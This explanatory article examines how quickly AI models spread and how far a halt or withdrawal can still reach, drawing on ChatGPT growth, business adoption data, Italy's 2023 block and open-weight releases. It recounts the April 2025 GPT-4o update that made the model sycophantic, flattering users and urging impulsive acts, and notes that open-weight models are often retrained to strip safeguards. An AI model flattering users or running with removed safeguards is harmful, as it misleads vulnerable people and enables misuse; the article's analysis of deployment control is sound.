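# How fast new AI models spread, and how long a halt can still work

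## What a halt can reach, and how spread is measured

When a company releases a new AI model, people use it, other companies build it into their products, and sometimes outsiders copy the model itself. The developer or a government may later want to withdraw it, perhaps because someone has found a dangerous ability that pre-release tests missed. A halt is an order or decision that stops a model from being offered, used or distributed. What a halt can still achieve depends partly on how far the model has spread by then, and even more on the form the spread took.

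The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in 1980, drawing on nuclear power, pollution and the history of the car. In what is now called the Collingridge dilemma, society could control a technology early on but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. His remedy was to prefer technologies whose mistakes people can correct, and to keep alternatives available. A law review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tests the dilemma against some forty years of experience and finds it real but less crippling than its starkest form. For example, countries cleaned up cars after millions of dirty ones were already on the road, and civil aviation became extraordinarily safe. The article adds that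 letting controls lag and then catch up works only if nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime, which matters a good deal for AI models.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer can do about a dangerous AI model after release. Most work on the subject at the time dealt with testing before release. The paper lists five kinds of correction: blocking particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing or filtering some of its abilities, forbidding certain uses, and shutting the model down. Only shutdown is a halt in the full sense. The scheme leaves out the large class of models that anyone can download, for which the paper describes such restrictions as "largely unenforceable".

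### Hosted models and open-weight models

A language model consists of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training, and fairly ordinary software that uses them to turn one text into another. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer or its partners control. People use the model through a website or an app, and businesses connect their software to it through an interface called an API. Each request goes to a data centre, where the model runs, and only the answer comes back. Users have no copy of the model, so they can't keep using it after the service stops. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls this gives a host: watching for abuse, slowing down or cutting off a customer, changing the safeguards and discontinuing the model.

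Several large developers also sell their models through cloud companies. AWS's *Data protection* page says that for Bedrock, Amazon's service for offering such models, Amazon makes a "deep copy" of the provider's software in accounts that Amazon owns and operates and that the provider cannot access. Halting such a model completely presumably requires Amazon to act as well, so an order addressed only to the developer may leave part of the service running until Amazon acts.

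Sometimes only the customer can shut a model down. Axios, in *Anthropic* (2026), reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in a court filing that it had no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" for it once the Pentagon had deployed it. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, because it was then fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the Pentagon. The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The passage Huamani quotes concerns altering the model's design, which is a different power from switching off an installed copy.

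The developer of an open-weight model uploads the weights to a platform such as Hugging Face, where anyone can download them, run them on their own or rented machines, change them and pass them on. The developer has none of the control over downloaded copies that a host has over a hosted model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found that an April 2025 update of the hosted GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI co-wrote, states that such models "cannot be retroactively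 closed".

Some models are hosted at first and have their weights published later. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights last. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) treats access as a spectrum but places the critical boundary where the weights become public. Until then, a halt works as it would on any hosted model.

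### Five things that spread

A headline figure for a model's spread may count any of five things, and a halt affects each differently.

The number of users is the most familiar measure of spread, but it is a poor guide to how much they use the model. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* cites a statement by OpenAI's chief executive that the volume of tokens across the company's systems grew fiftyfold between November 2023 and October 2024. A token is about three quarters of an English word, and companies use it as the unit for counting and billing model use. Over the same months, the number of ChatGPT users grew about threefold at most. User counts also measure the spread of a product more than of a model, since the developer can replace the model underneath. Epoch AI found that on OpenRouter, a marketplace for API access, almost all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one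 within two months. The developer may therefore lose few users when one model is halted if another can take its place.

Business integrations are software that sends requests to a model through its API. There are far fewer integrations than users, but one integration can serve thousands of people who don't know which model they are using. If the model is hosted, a halt stops every integration at once, including those that have no replacement.

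People can download a model only if its weights are public. Platforms count downloads, but this is a poor measure of how many copies exist. An automated system may download the same file a hundred times, and the platform doesn't record copies that people pass to each other. Casper and colleagues write that open-weight models are hard to manage partly because their real-world spread is hard to track.

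Derivatives are models made from another model's weights by further training, merging with other models, or compression. A quantized version, for instance, is compressed to need less memory, usually with little loss of ability. Derivatives have new names and owners, so an order that names only the original may not cover them. Casper and colleagues report that people have trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Someone needs to do that work only once. Tse and colleagues describe how a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and release the result for ordinary users, who need no skill beyond downloading it. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct a model's ancestry from its weights alone, which would help an authority find derivatives but not stop them.

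In the remaining kind of spread, other developers train their own models to do the same things, without copying the original. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, with the gap shrinking. An order to one developer does not bind the others, so even a perfect halt of a hosted model removes a dangerous ability from the world only until another developer's model has it.

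### Reach, halt delay and halt window

The reach of a halt is the share of a model's use or copies that would stop if the party under order complied. At time t after release,

R(t) = C(t) / N(t)

where N(t) is all the use of the model, or all the copies of it, and C(t) is the part that would stop. R lies between 0 and 1. A figure for R means little until one knows what it counts (users, tokens or copies) and who has to obey. An order to a developer and its cloud partners reaches further than an order to the developer alone.

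Halts also take time. The halt delay D runs from the release to the completed halt and has three parts:

D = detection + decision + execution

These parts roughly follow the stages that O'Brien and colleagues borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity. They put preparation first, because advance planning shortens every later stage. One of their invented scenarios shows how short the delay could be once trouble starts. A hosted model begins to give strange answers between one and two in the morning. Customers mark the answers as unsatisfactory, and when the rate passes 3 percent, an automatic limit suspends access for all but a few essential users. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that someone or something has hacked the system. The chief executive is asleep, but the plan allows the team's leader to shut the model down without asking. The staffing in this scenario is optimistic,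 and the fault shows up in the traffic within an hour, in a model that has been public for only a week.

Open-weight models have no central traffic to monitor. Tse and colleagues suggest watching for indirect signs, such as abuse of comparable hosted models or altered versions appearing on public platforms, but acknowledge that much would still go unseen. Detection is therefore likely to be slowest for open-weight models, which also leave the least time for it.

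The halt window W(r) is the longest halt delay D for which reach R(D) is still above a chosen level r. If R(D) equals r at some delay, the halt must come slightly sooner. The right level depends on the danger. Stopping 90 percent of a model's use is a success if the model gives bad legal advice, but if it could help a handful of people make a weapon, an order that misses even 1 percent of use may fail to prevent the harm.

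### An invented example

Suppose a hosted model has 10,000 users on the day of its release and the number doubles every week. One user in a hundred uses an isolated installation that the developer cannot switch off. Suppose also that another developer publishes an open-weight model and runs 100 copies on its own servers, while outsiders download 1,000 copies a day. Nobody deletes a copy or passes one on.

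| Time since release | Hosted model: users | Reach, by users | Open-weight model: copies | Reach, by copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 10,000 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 day | about 11,000 | 0.99 | 1,100 | 0.09 |
| 1 week | 20,000 | 0.99 | 7,100 | 0.014 |
| 4 weeks | 160,000 | 0.99 | 28,100 | 0.004 |
| 8 weeks | 2,560,000 | 0.99 | 56,100 | 0.002 |

The hosted model spreads much faster, but its reach stays constant because C grows in step with N, so at r = 0.9 its halt window has no end. For the open-weight model, C stays at 100 while N grows, so R(t) = 100 / (100 + 1,000t), with t in days. Reach falls to 0.9 after 16 minutes and to one half after 2 hours and 24 minutes. Slower spread would help very little. At 500 downloads a day, reach would fall to 0.9 after 32 minutes, which is still too short for any developer to detect a hidden danger, decide what to do and carry out a halt.

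Reach may be much higher when measured by tokens processed instead of copies. Most downloaded copies may sit idle, and the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so the developer's own 100 copies might well process 60 percent of all tokens in the fourth week. Reach by tokens would then be 0.6, while reach by copies would be 0.004. The halt would interrupt most everyday use but leave nearly every copy available for misuse. The interruption might also be temporary, since customers could move to another company that runs the same weights.

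An authority could also order the platforms to remove the files. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), nothing can roll back all existing copies, but removal is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, while motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. In the example, removal in the fourth week would leave the 28,000 outside copies in place but cut off the main supply of new ones. R covers only existing copies, so a halt with almost no reach can still slow the spread.

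### Harm and disruption

Fast growth can make a halt urgent even where reach stays near 1, because harm accumulates with use. Suppose that the hosted model in the example causes one serious harm for every 100,000 weeks of individual use, and that the number of users changes only at the end of each week. The first four weeks add up to 150,000 user-weeks and an expected 1.5 harms. By the end of the eighth week, the totals are 2.55 million user-weeks and 25.5 expected harms. Waiting the extra four weeks multiplies the expected harm by 17, even though an order would reach 99 percent of users at either date.

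The disruption a halt causes also grows, probably faster than the number of users, because people come to rely on what they use. If 5 percent of users depend on the model after four weeks, a halt leaves 8,000 people in difficulty. If 20 percent depend on it after eight weeks, it leaves 512,000, or 64 times as many. If the model's weights are open, harm can continue after the halt through copies the order missed, and people who run their own copies suffer no interruption.

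O'Brien and colleagues expected dependence to deepen as more people adopted a model and put it to more sensitive uses, and they feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw it. They therefore wanted developers to agree on fallbacks with their customers beforehand, such as an older model or a human operator. The shutdowns they could cite in 2023 were easier, because hardly anyone had had time to build anything on the systems being withdrawn. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which had turned abusive, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made things up, after three days.

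## ChatGPT: years to gain a billion users, days to change the model they use

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on the company's hosted models, on 30 November 2022. ChatGPT took more than three and a half years to gain a billion weekly users, growth that people often cite as the measure of how fast AI spreads. But OpenAI can give most of those users a new model within days and take one away about as fast.

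### From 100 million users to 1.2 billion

The best-known figure, 100 million users in about two months, is an outside estimate that analysts at the bank UBS derived from web traffic data in early 2023. It counts everyone who used ChatGPT at least once in a month. Epoch AI uses the word "purportedly" when it repeats the growth record based on this estimate.

OpenAI's own figures count weekly ChatGPT users, so they start lower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave totals of 100 million for November 2023 and more than 800 million for October 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). Combining the UBS estimate with this series would make it look as if ChatGPT gained no users for most of 2023.

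Between those two dates, ChatGPT passed 200 million weekly users in August 2024 (문, *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 2026) and had about 400 million in February 2025 (TNW, *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, 2026). OpenAI announced 900 million in February 2026 (eWeek, *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, 2026).

On 28 July, Palazzolo and Woo reported that ChatGPT was about to reach a billion weekly active users (*OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI announced that its models had more than a billion "active users", without the word "weekly" (*Building abundant intelligence*, 2026). CTV News explained that this total also included users of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and ChatGPT Work, its product for longer office tasks.

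The latest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users, has a similar ambiguity, but it very probably covers ChatGPT alone. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could mean the users of all products together. But Altman said at the same event that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (Rocha, 2026). *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex separately. In November, OpenAI's head of consumer products again gave 1.2 billion for ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026). If OpenAI did include the other 35 million, they make up only 3 percent of the total.

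A doubling time makes the stages of this growth comparable. If the number of users rises from N₁ to N₂ over a period Δt, the doubling time T is

T = Δt × ln 2 / ln(N₂ / N₁)

For example, users rose from 800 million to 900 million in about five months, from October 2025 to February 2026, so T = 5 × 0.693 / 0.118, or about 29 months.

| Period | Weekly users, in millions | Length in months | Users added per month | Doubling time |
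|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 to 200 | 9 to 10 | about 10 million | 9 to 10 months |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 to 400 | 6 | 33 million | 6 months |
| February to October 2025 | 400 to 800 | 8 | 50 million | 8 months |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | 800 to 900 | 5 | 20 million | 29 months |
| February to July 2026 | 900 to 1,000 | 5 | 20 million | 33 months |
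| July to September 2026 | 1,000 to 1,200 | 2 | 100 million | 8 months |

ChatGPT's growth was fastest in late 2024 and most of 2025, then slowed sharply in the autumn of 2025, though the slowdown may have begun a little earlier. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) puts ChatGPT at nearly 800 million users by August 2025, whereas Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* gives OpenAI's own figure for that month as 700 million. If the higher figure is right, ChatGPT gained almost no users between August and October.

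OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*, drawing on Palazzolo and Woo's report, attributes the slowdown to stronger competition and a backlash against GPT-5, which OpenAI had put into ChatGPT that August. Epoch AI found that monthly users of Google's Gemini grew by about 30 percent between August and November 2025, while ChatGPT's grew by 5 percent. ChatGPT was also running out of new people to reach in rich countries, where 30 percent of internet users already used it every week by mid-2025.

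The jump in the summer of 2026 is harder to interpret because OpenAI announces round numbers with "more than" in front of them, and over two months the rounding can noticeably change the estimated growth rate. If ChatGPT had 1.05 billion weekly users at the end of July, the doubling time to September becomes 10 months instead of 8. Either way, growth had picked up again, though perhaps not for long, since OpenAI's figure on 3 December was still "more than 1.2 billion", according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

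Estimates of when ChatGPT reached a billion users differ. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that its app had a billion *monthly* users as early as May 2026, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time*.

Individual users also use ChatGPT more over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) follows a sample of accounts opened between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, people sent 50 percent more messages a day than in their first month and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The analysis leaves out accounts that sent no messages in their first 28 days, so it covers only people who started using ChatGPT soon after signing up. A halt would disrupt these people most, and they would lose more in their sixth month than in their first.

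### A new model reaches existing users at once

These figures describe a product whose underlying model has changed many times since 2022, often without a change of name. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and within a year released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new training. For the purposes of a halt, each was a new model, because it could behave differently from the version OpenAI had tested and people were used to.

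A new model in an existing product reaches that product's users without having to win them one by one. In April 2025, according to Epoch AI, about 95 percent of ChatGPT's users were on the free tier, where OpenAI largely decides which model answers. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), presents this as a commercial strength, writing that new capabilities have "a direct route to customers through products they already use". Faults spread the same way. The April 2025 update of GPT-4o took two days to reach the 500 million weekly users that ChatGPT had gathered over about 28 months.

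If a model with the rate of harm from the earlier invented example were put into a product with 500 million weekly users, the expected number of serious harms would be 5,000 after one week, compared with 1.5 after four weeks in the example. With 1.2 billion users, it would be 12,000. The reach of a halt stays high, but there is no early period when only a few people are exposed, unless the developer releases the model in stages. Slow detection therefore allows many serious harms from the first day.

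The doubling times in the table show how many users ChatGPT will have when the next model is released, but they don't help much in judging how quickly a halt must come after the release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has withdrawn one such update and described the episode in unusual detail in two published accounts. The update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, briefly attributes this to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May and is more candid.

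The second account explains the technical cause. In the last stage of training, a model writes answers, the developer's system scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes that had looked good on their own, weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

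The tests before release had a related weakness. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, as you would expect if training had pushed the model towards what people like. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the good results more weight than this vague warning from a few specialists, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

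So the first warning came before the release. After that, OpenAI gives the following sequence:

| Step | Date in April 2025 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout to users | Thursday 24 to Friday 25 | up to 48 hours |
| Monitoring of early use and feedback | to Sunday 27 | about 48 hours |
| New instructions to the model, as a stopgap | late Sunday 27 | hours after the problem had become clear |
| Start of the return to the previous version | Monday 28 | less than a day after the stopgap |
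| Completion | by Tuesday 29 | about 24 hours |

Between 96 and 144 hours passed from the start of the rollout to the completed rollback. Detection took about three days, the decision less than one, and the rollback itself one. The total is a range because OpenAI gives only the day for most of these steps, and hours just for the last.

On Sunday night, as a stopgap, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Such a change softens a model's behaviour without replacing the model. OpenAI could make it within hours, while the full rollback took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. A developer who cared only about stopping the model could probably have moved faster by accepting an outage.

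All the timing comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in looking quick. The rough timeline is still credible, because users were complaining publicly that weekend and Altman acknowledged the problem on Sunday.

Epoch AI put ChatGPT's daily users at 160 million in March 2025. At that level, the faulty version would have had 480 million person-days of use in the three days from Friday to the stopgap on Sunday night. The true number is lower if some people had chosen another model, and higher if the product had grown since March. A halt delay of five days is short by the standards of almost any other industry, but it still allowed several hundred million person-days of use.

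This fault was also relatively easy to detect, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations and annoyed users posted examples online. If a model helped one person in a million with something dangerous, almost everyone else would get normal answers, and the person it helped would have no reason to complain. That kind of fault could easily go unnoticed for longer than a weekend. OpenAI had not announced the update, which it expected to be subtle, so users who saw a change had no announcement to connect it with.

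The rollback was also easy to carry out because OpenAI still had the previous version, which people knew and which did the same job. OpenAI could remove a model from hundreds of millions of users without leaving any of them without a service.

### GPT-5, and the model some users would not give up

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. It began giving the model to free users and most paying users that day. On 8 August Altman said that reaching everyone was taking a little longer than planned, but most users still had the new model within days. Organisations on the Enterprise and Edu plans began getting it about a week after the launch.

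GPT-5 also changed which kind of model people used. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers, so it is slower but better at hard problems. Before August, people had to select one from a menu, and few did. GPT-5 came with a router, which sends each question to either a reasoning model or a faster one. On 10 August Altman reported that the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from less than 1 percent to 7 percent among free users, and from 7 to 24 percent among Plus subscribers.

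Between August and October, ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about a seventh. Daily use of reasoning among free users had grown at least sevenfold in three days. Even if ChatGPT had no more daily users than in March, about nine million more free users were using reasoning each day. The total number of users did not reflect this change, which was the largest in what those users could do.

Still, the large majority of free users did not use a reasoning model on a typical day. In December 2025 Epoch AI wrote that only a small fraction of users regularly used the reasoning modes. The same month, according to *Wired*, OpenAI switched off the automatic router for free users and made a faster model their default. A developer can thus take an ability away from most of its users by changing a default, without withdrawing any model.

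At the launch, OpenAI also removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others described it as a friend or companion and found GPT-5 cold by comparison. Within a day Altman promised to let Plus subscribers keep GPT-4o, and within a week it was back for all paying users. Altman conceded that it was a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on, and said people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies.

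Only paying users got GPT-4o back. If about 95 percent of users were still on the free tier, the original withdrawal remained in force for nearly everyone. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT a second time on 13 February 2026, 190 days after the first withdrawal. It gave two weeks' notice and left the model available to businesses through the API for the time being. OpenAI said that by then only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

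That figure understates the attachment, because only paying users could choose GPT-4o. They made up a little over 5 percent of all users in February 2026, according to eWeek. If OpenAI's 0.1 percent refers to all users, about 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o still did so every day. The group was small, but there was a new wave of protest in February, and OpenAI did not give way this time.

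The episode is decent evidence that attachment makes a model harder to withdraw. The large reservation is that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, so it could reverse itself without admitting any danger. A government order, or a clear finding that the model was dangerous, would have made it much harder to give in to customers. But evidence of danger may be unclear. In November 2025, seven lawsuits filed in California alleged that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and delusions, and the model stayed available to subscribers for three more months. The warmth that people wanted back was also close to the trait that OpenAI had tried to reduce in April.

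The two withdrawals of 2025 also show that a capable replacement isn't always enough to prevent protest. In August, some users wanted the old model back even though the new one was better on most tests. There was no comparable protest in April, when users got back a version they knew. A developer planning a fallback for a halt would do well to keep an earlier version of the same model ready, provided that version doesn't have the same fault.

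### Italy's block in 2023

OpenAI chose to make both of those withdrawals, but Italy had forced one much earlier. On 30 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no adequate legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not inform people properly and did not check users' ages. A fault ten days earlier had also exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. OpenAI blocked access from Italy on 31 March and restored it on 28 April.

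Of the 121 days between ChatGPT's release and the block, about one was spent carrying out the block. The rest were spent noticing the problems and deciding to act. April 2025 followed the same pattern over a shorter period. A host can switch a service off quickly, but reaching the decision takes longer.

In April the Garante set out terms for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining how it used personal data, let people object to the use of their data for training, offer ways to correct or delete false information about them, and ask users to confirm their age. It also had to submit a plan for proper age verification. OpenAI met enough of these demands within the month for the service to resume. It did not have to replace the model.

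The block worked by location, so people in Italy could get around it with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another country, or with the anonymity network Tor. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared Italy with other European countries and found a significant rise in searches for such tools and in the use of Tor. It also tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing platform. Output in Italy fell by around 50 percent over the first two business days and then recovered.

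Losing a four-month-old tool can't by itself explain a fall of half. Kreitmeir and Raschky attribute much of the disruption to the effort of getting around the block, which also fits the quick recovery. Programmers are better than most people at getting around blocks, so the study may overstate how easily the rest of the country regained access. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same two economists, uses data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and reports a more mixed result. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code during the block, while experienced ones got less done on routine tasks. The lost output was therefore temporary, and it's doubtful whether there was a loss overall.

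These studies measure the harm the block caused better than how many people it stopped. The rise in Tor use shows that some people got around it, but not what share of Italy's users they were, so nobody can reliably estimate R. People in Italy could also still legally use much the same technology through Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It stayed available throughout because the order was addressed to OpenAI and concerned ChatGPT.

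## Business use: connected on the first day, dependent later

Many businesses, like Microsoft with its Bing chatbot, build products and internal tools on another company's hosted model. A business that is already connected can send work to a new model within minutes of its release, but it usually takes months to become dependent on it. An early halt is therefore often just a nuisance, while a late one can break products or tools that the business can't quickly replace.

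### From a changed line to a changed routine

Each API request contains the model's name, text for the model to process and a key that identifies the customer. To try a new model from the same developer, a programmer often changes only the name. To try another developer's model, the programmer needs a new account and may have to write requests in a slightly different form. Many businesses avoid that work by using a gateway, a service that accepts requests in one standard form and passes each to the model the customer has chosen. Switching models on the gateway run by Vercel, a web hosting company, is "a one-line change", according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

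A gateway can also switch models without anyone changing the code, by sending the same request to another model if the first returns an error or takes too long. About 3.5 percent of requests succeeded only after such a fallback, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, which covers the seven months to April 2026. If a halted model returned errors, software with a fallback in place would switch to another model automatically. Heavy users are well prepared for this, since teams sending more than ten million requests a month regularly used 35 models on average, compared with three for teams sending between 1,000 and 10,000.

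Testing takes longer, because two models can give different answers to the same request. Suppose an insurer uses a model to sort claims and has kept 500 old claims whose correct category it knows. The old model sorts 470 of them correctly and the new one 480. But the new model may get 12 claims wrong that the old one got right, and someone has to find out whether those 12 have anything in common. Running the comparison might take an hour, but reading the results, rewriting the instructions and trying the new model on a small part of the live work can easily take weeks.

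A business may also need to review its contracts before adopting a new model, even one from a familiar supplier. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Hammond, 2026) describes the slow uptake of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model. In it, Ara Kharazian, chief economist at Ramp, which provides payment cards and spending software to businesses, attributes part of the slow uptake to government rules on data retention. A business that has promised its clients to delete their data quickly may be unable to use a model subject to such rules, even if the technical change is easy.

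Staff habits probably change most slowly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine percent of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. The survey predates the stronger models of mid-2026, and executives may not be typical of their staff. Still, few of these firms had reorganised their work around AI.

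### How much business use a new model wins

Ramp has some of the best public figures on particular models, because it can see what its customers pay for. Its *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in July 2026, Fable 5 accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship, accounted for 25 percent of the tokens they bought from OpenAI and 23 percent of their spending on its models. July was Fable 5's first full month on sale, because the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw it for most of June.

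Fable 5's two percentages differ because of its price, and they imply that a Fable 5 token cost about twice as much as the average token from Anthropic's other models. Token counts are better for estimating how much work a halt would interrupt. Spending gives a better, though still rough, estimate of how much customers value that work.

The figures cover only businesses that use Ramp's software for managing token purchases. Ramp notes that this group leans towards technology companies, and expects Fable 5's share among businesses in general to be even lower.

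Hammond reported that Fable 5 had levelled off at about 11 percent of spending on Anthropic's models by late August, breaking a pattern of companies defaulting to the most powerful model available. Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper Anthropic model launched on 24 July, had already overtaken it.

Opus 5 may have overtaken Fable 5 within days. Willison (2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic, in which Fable 5 has 8.0 percent and Opus 5 has 3.5 percent. But Opus 5 was on sale for only eight days that month. If total spending was steady from day to day, Opus 5 averaged 13 or 14 percent of it on those days, well above Fable 5's average for the month. The ten models in the breakdown account for only 63 percent of the total, so the total probably includes spending that Ramp could not assign to a model. That would explain why Fable 5's share is lower here than in the other July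 figure.

Vercel's customers used Fable 5 more than the businesses in Ramp's sample did. In July, it accounted for 13.2 percent of all spending on Vercel's gateway, and Anthropic's models together accounted for 65.1 percent. Fable 5 made up about a fifth of spending on Anthropic's models, nearly twice its share in Ramp's sample. Vercel's customers are mostly teams building software, who have more use for a very capable model than an ordinary office does. Vercel also values every request at the published price, whereas Ramp measures what businesses spend.

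| Model, July 2026 | Sample | Share of the developer's tokens | Share of spending on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Ramp, token-management customers | 6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ramp, token-management customers | 25% | 23% |
| Fable 5 | Ramp, wider breakdown | not given | 8.0% |
| Opus 5, on sale for eight days | Ramp, wider breakdown | not given | 3.5% |
| Fable 5 | Vercel's gateway | not given | about 20% |

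A new version of a model that businesses already use can spread much faster than an expensive new flagship. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-priced Anthropic model, had taken most of the Sonnet family's traffic on Vercel's gateway by its first full month. The older versions were still available, so customers moved by choice.

Management can also change model use across a whole company. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some businesses had introduced company-wide defaults to reduce their use of the most powerful models, because cheaper ones did well enough. A similar setting would let a company comply with a halt quickly, at least where staff use the model through tools the company manages.

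### Early users who stay

Researchers have to follow groups of users over time to learn whether customers stay, because monthly shares don't show this. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) does so with records from OpenRouter, the marketplace for API access. The dataset covers more than 100 trillion tokens from about two years, with most of the analysis on the 13 months to November 2025. It includes the time, the model, the number of tokens and the customer's billing location, but not what people wrote.

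A retention curve shows what share of the people who first used a model in a given month still use it one month later, two months later and so on. Aubakirova and colleagues found that for some models, certain early groups, which they call foundational cohorts, kept using the model far longer than people who started later. If a model were equally useful to everyone, the curves for different starting months would look much alike.

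They call this the "Glass Slipper" effect, after Cinderella. In their account, some users have a task that no earlier model handled well. When a new model handles it well, they adopt it early and have little reason to switch. People who arrive later are more often experimenting, or already have a model that works.

This explanation is plausible, but the curves alone can't prove it. People who try a model in its first month may already be more committed, or may have larger projects that are harder to move. Either way, some of the people a halt would hurt most are using the model in its first weeks, when total use is still small.

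OpenRouter's users are also unusual because many choose the service to compare models, so they probably switch more readily than a company with one long-term supplier. And the sample is small compared with the largest developers' traffic. a16z's *State of AI*, a summary from the venture capital firm that co-wrote the study, puts the traffic on OpenAI's own API in October 2025 at about 8.6 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, OpenAI would process 100 trillion tokens in less than 12 days.

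The retention study's finding that early users stay loyal is compatible with the quick move to Anthropic's newest models that Epoch AI found on OpenRouter, because the study counts people, whereas Epoch AI measured shares of use. A customer can keep one small program on an old model and send all new work to its successor. That customer still counts as retained, even though the old model's share of use has collapsed.

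### Rise and fall in scientific work

Scientists who use language models in their research leave a longer record than business customers, because they publish which model they used. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) traced 62 models through 108,514 papers that cited them between 2019 and 2025. Trišović used another language model to classify, from the sentences around each citation, whether the researchers had used the cited model in their method or only mentioned it. By this test, researchers had used a cited model in 22,504 of the papers.

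Trišović defines the time to peak as the time from a model's release until the number of papers using it is highest, and the lifespan as how long that number stays at or above half its maximum. Both are relative to the model's own peak, so a little-used model can be compared with a popular one. Trišović fitted a quadratic curve to each model's yearly counts, which smooths out random changes from year to year.

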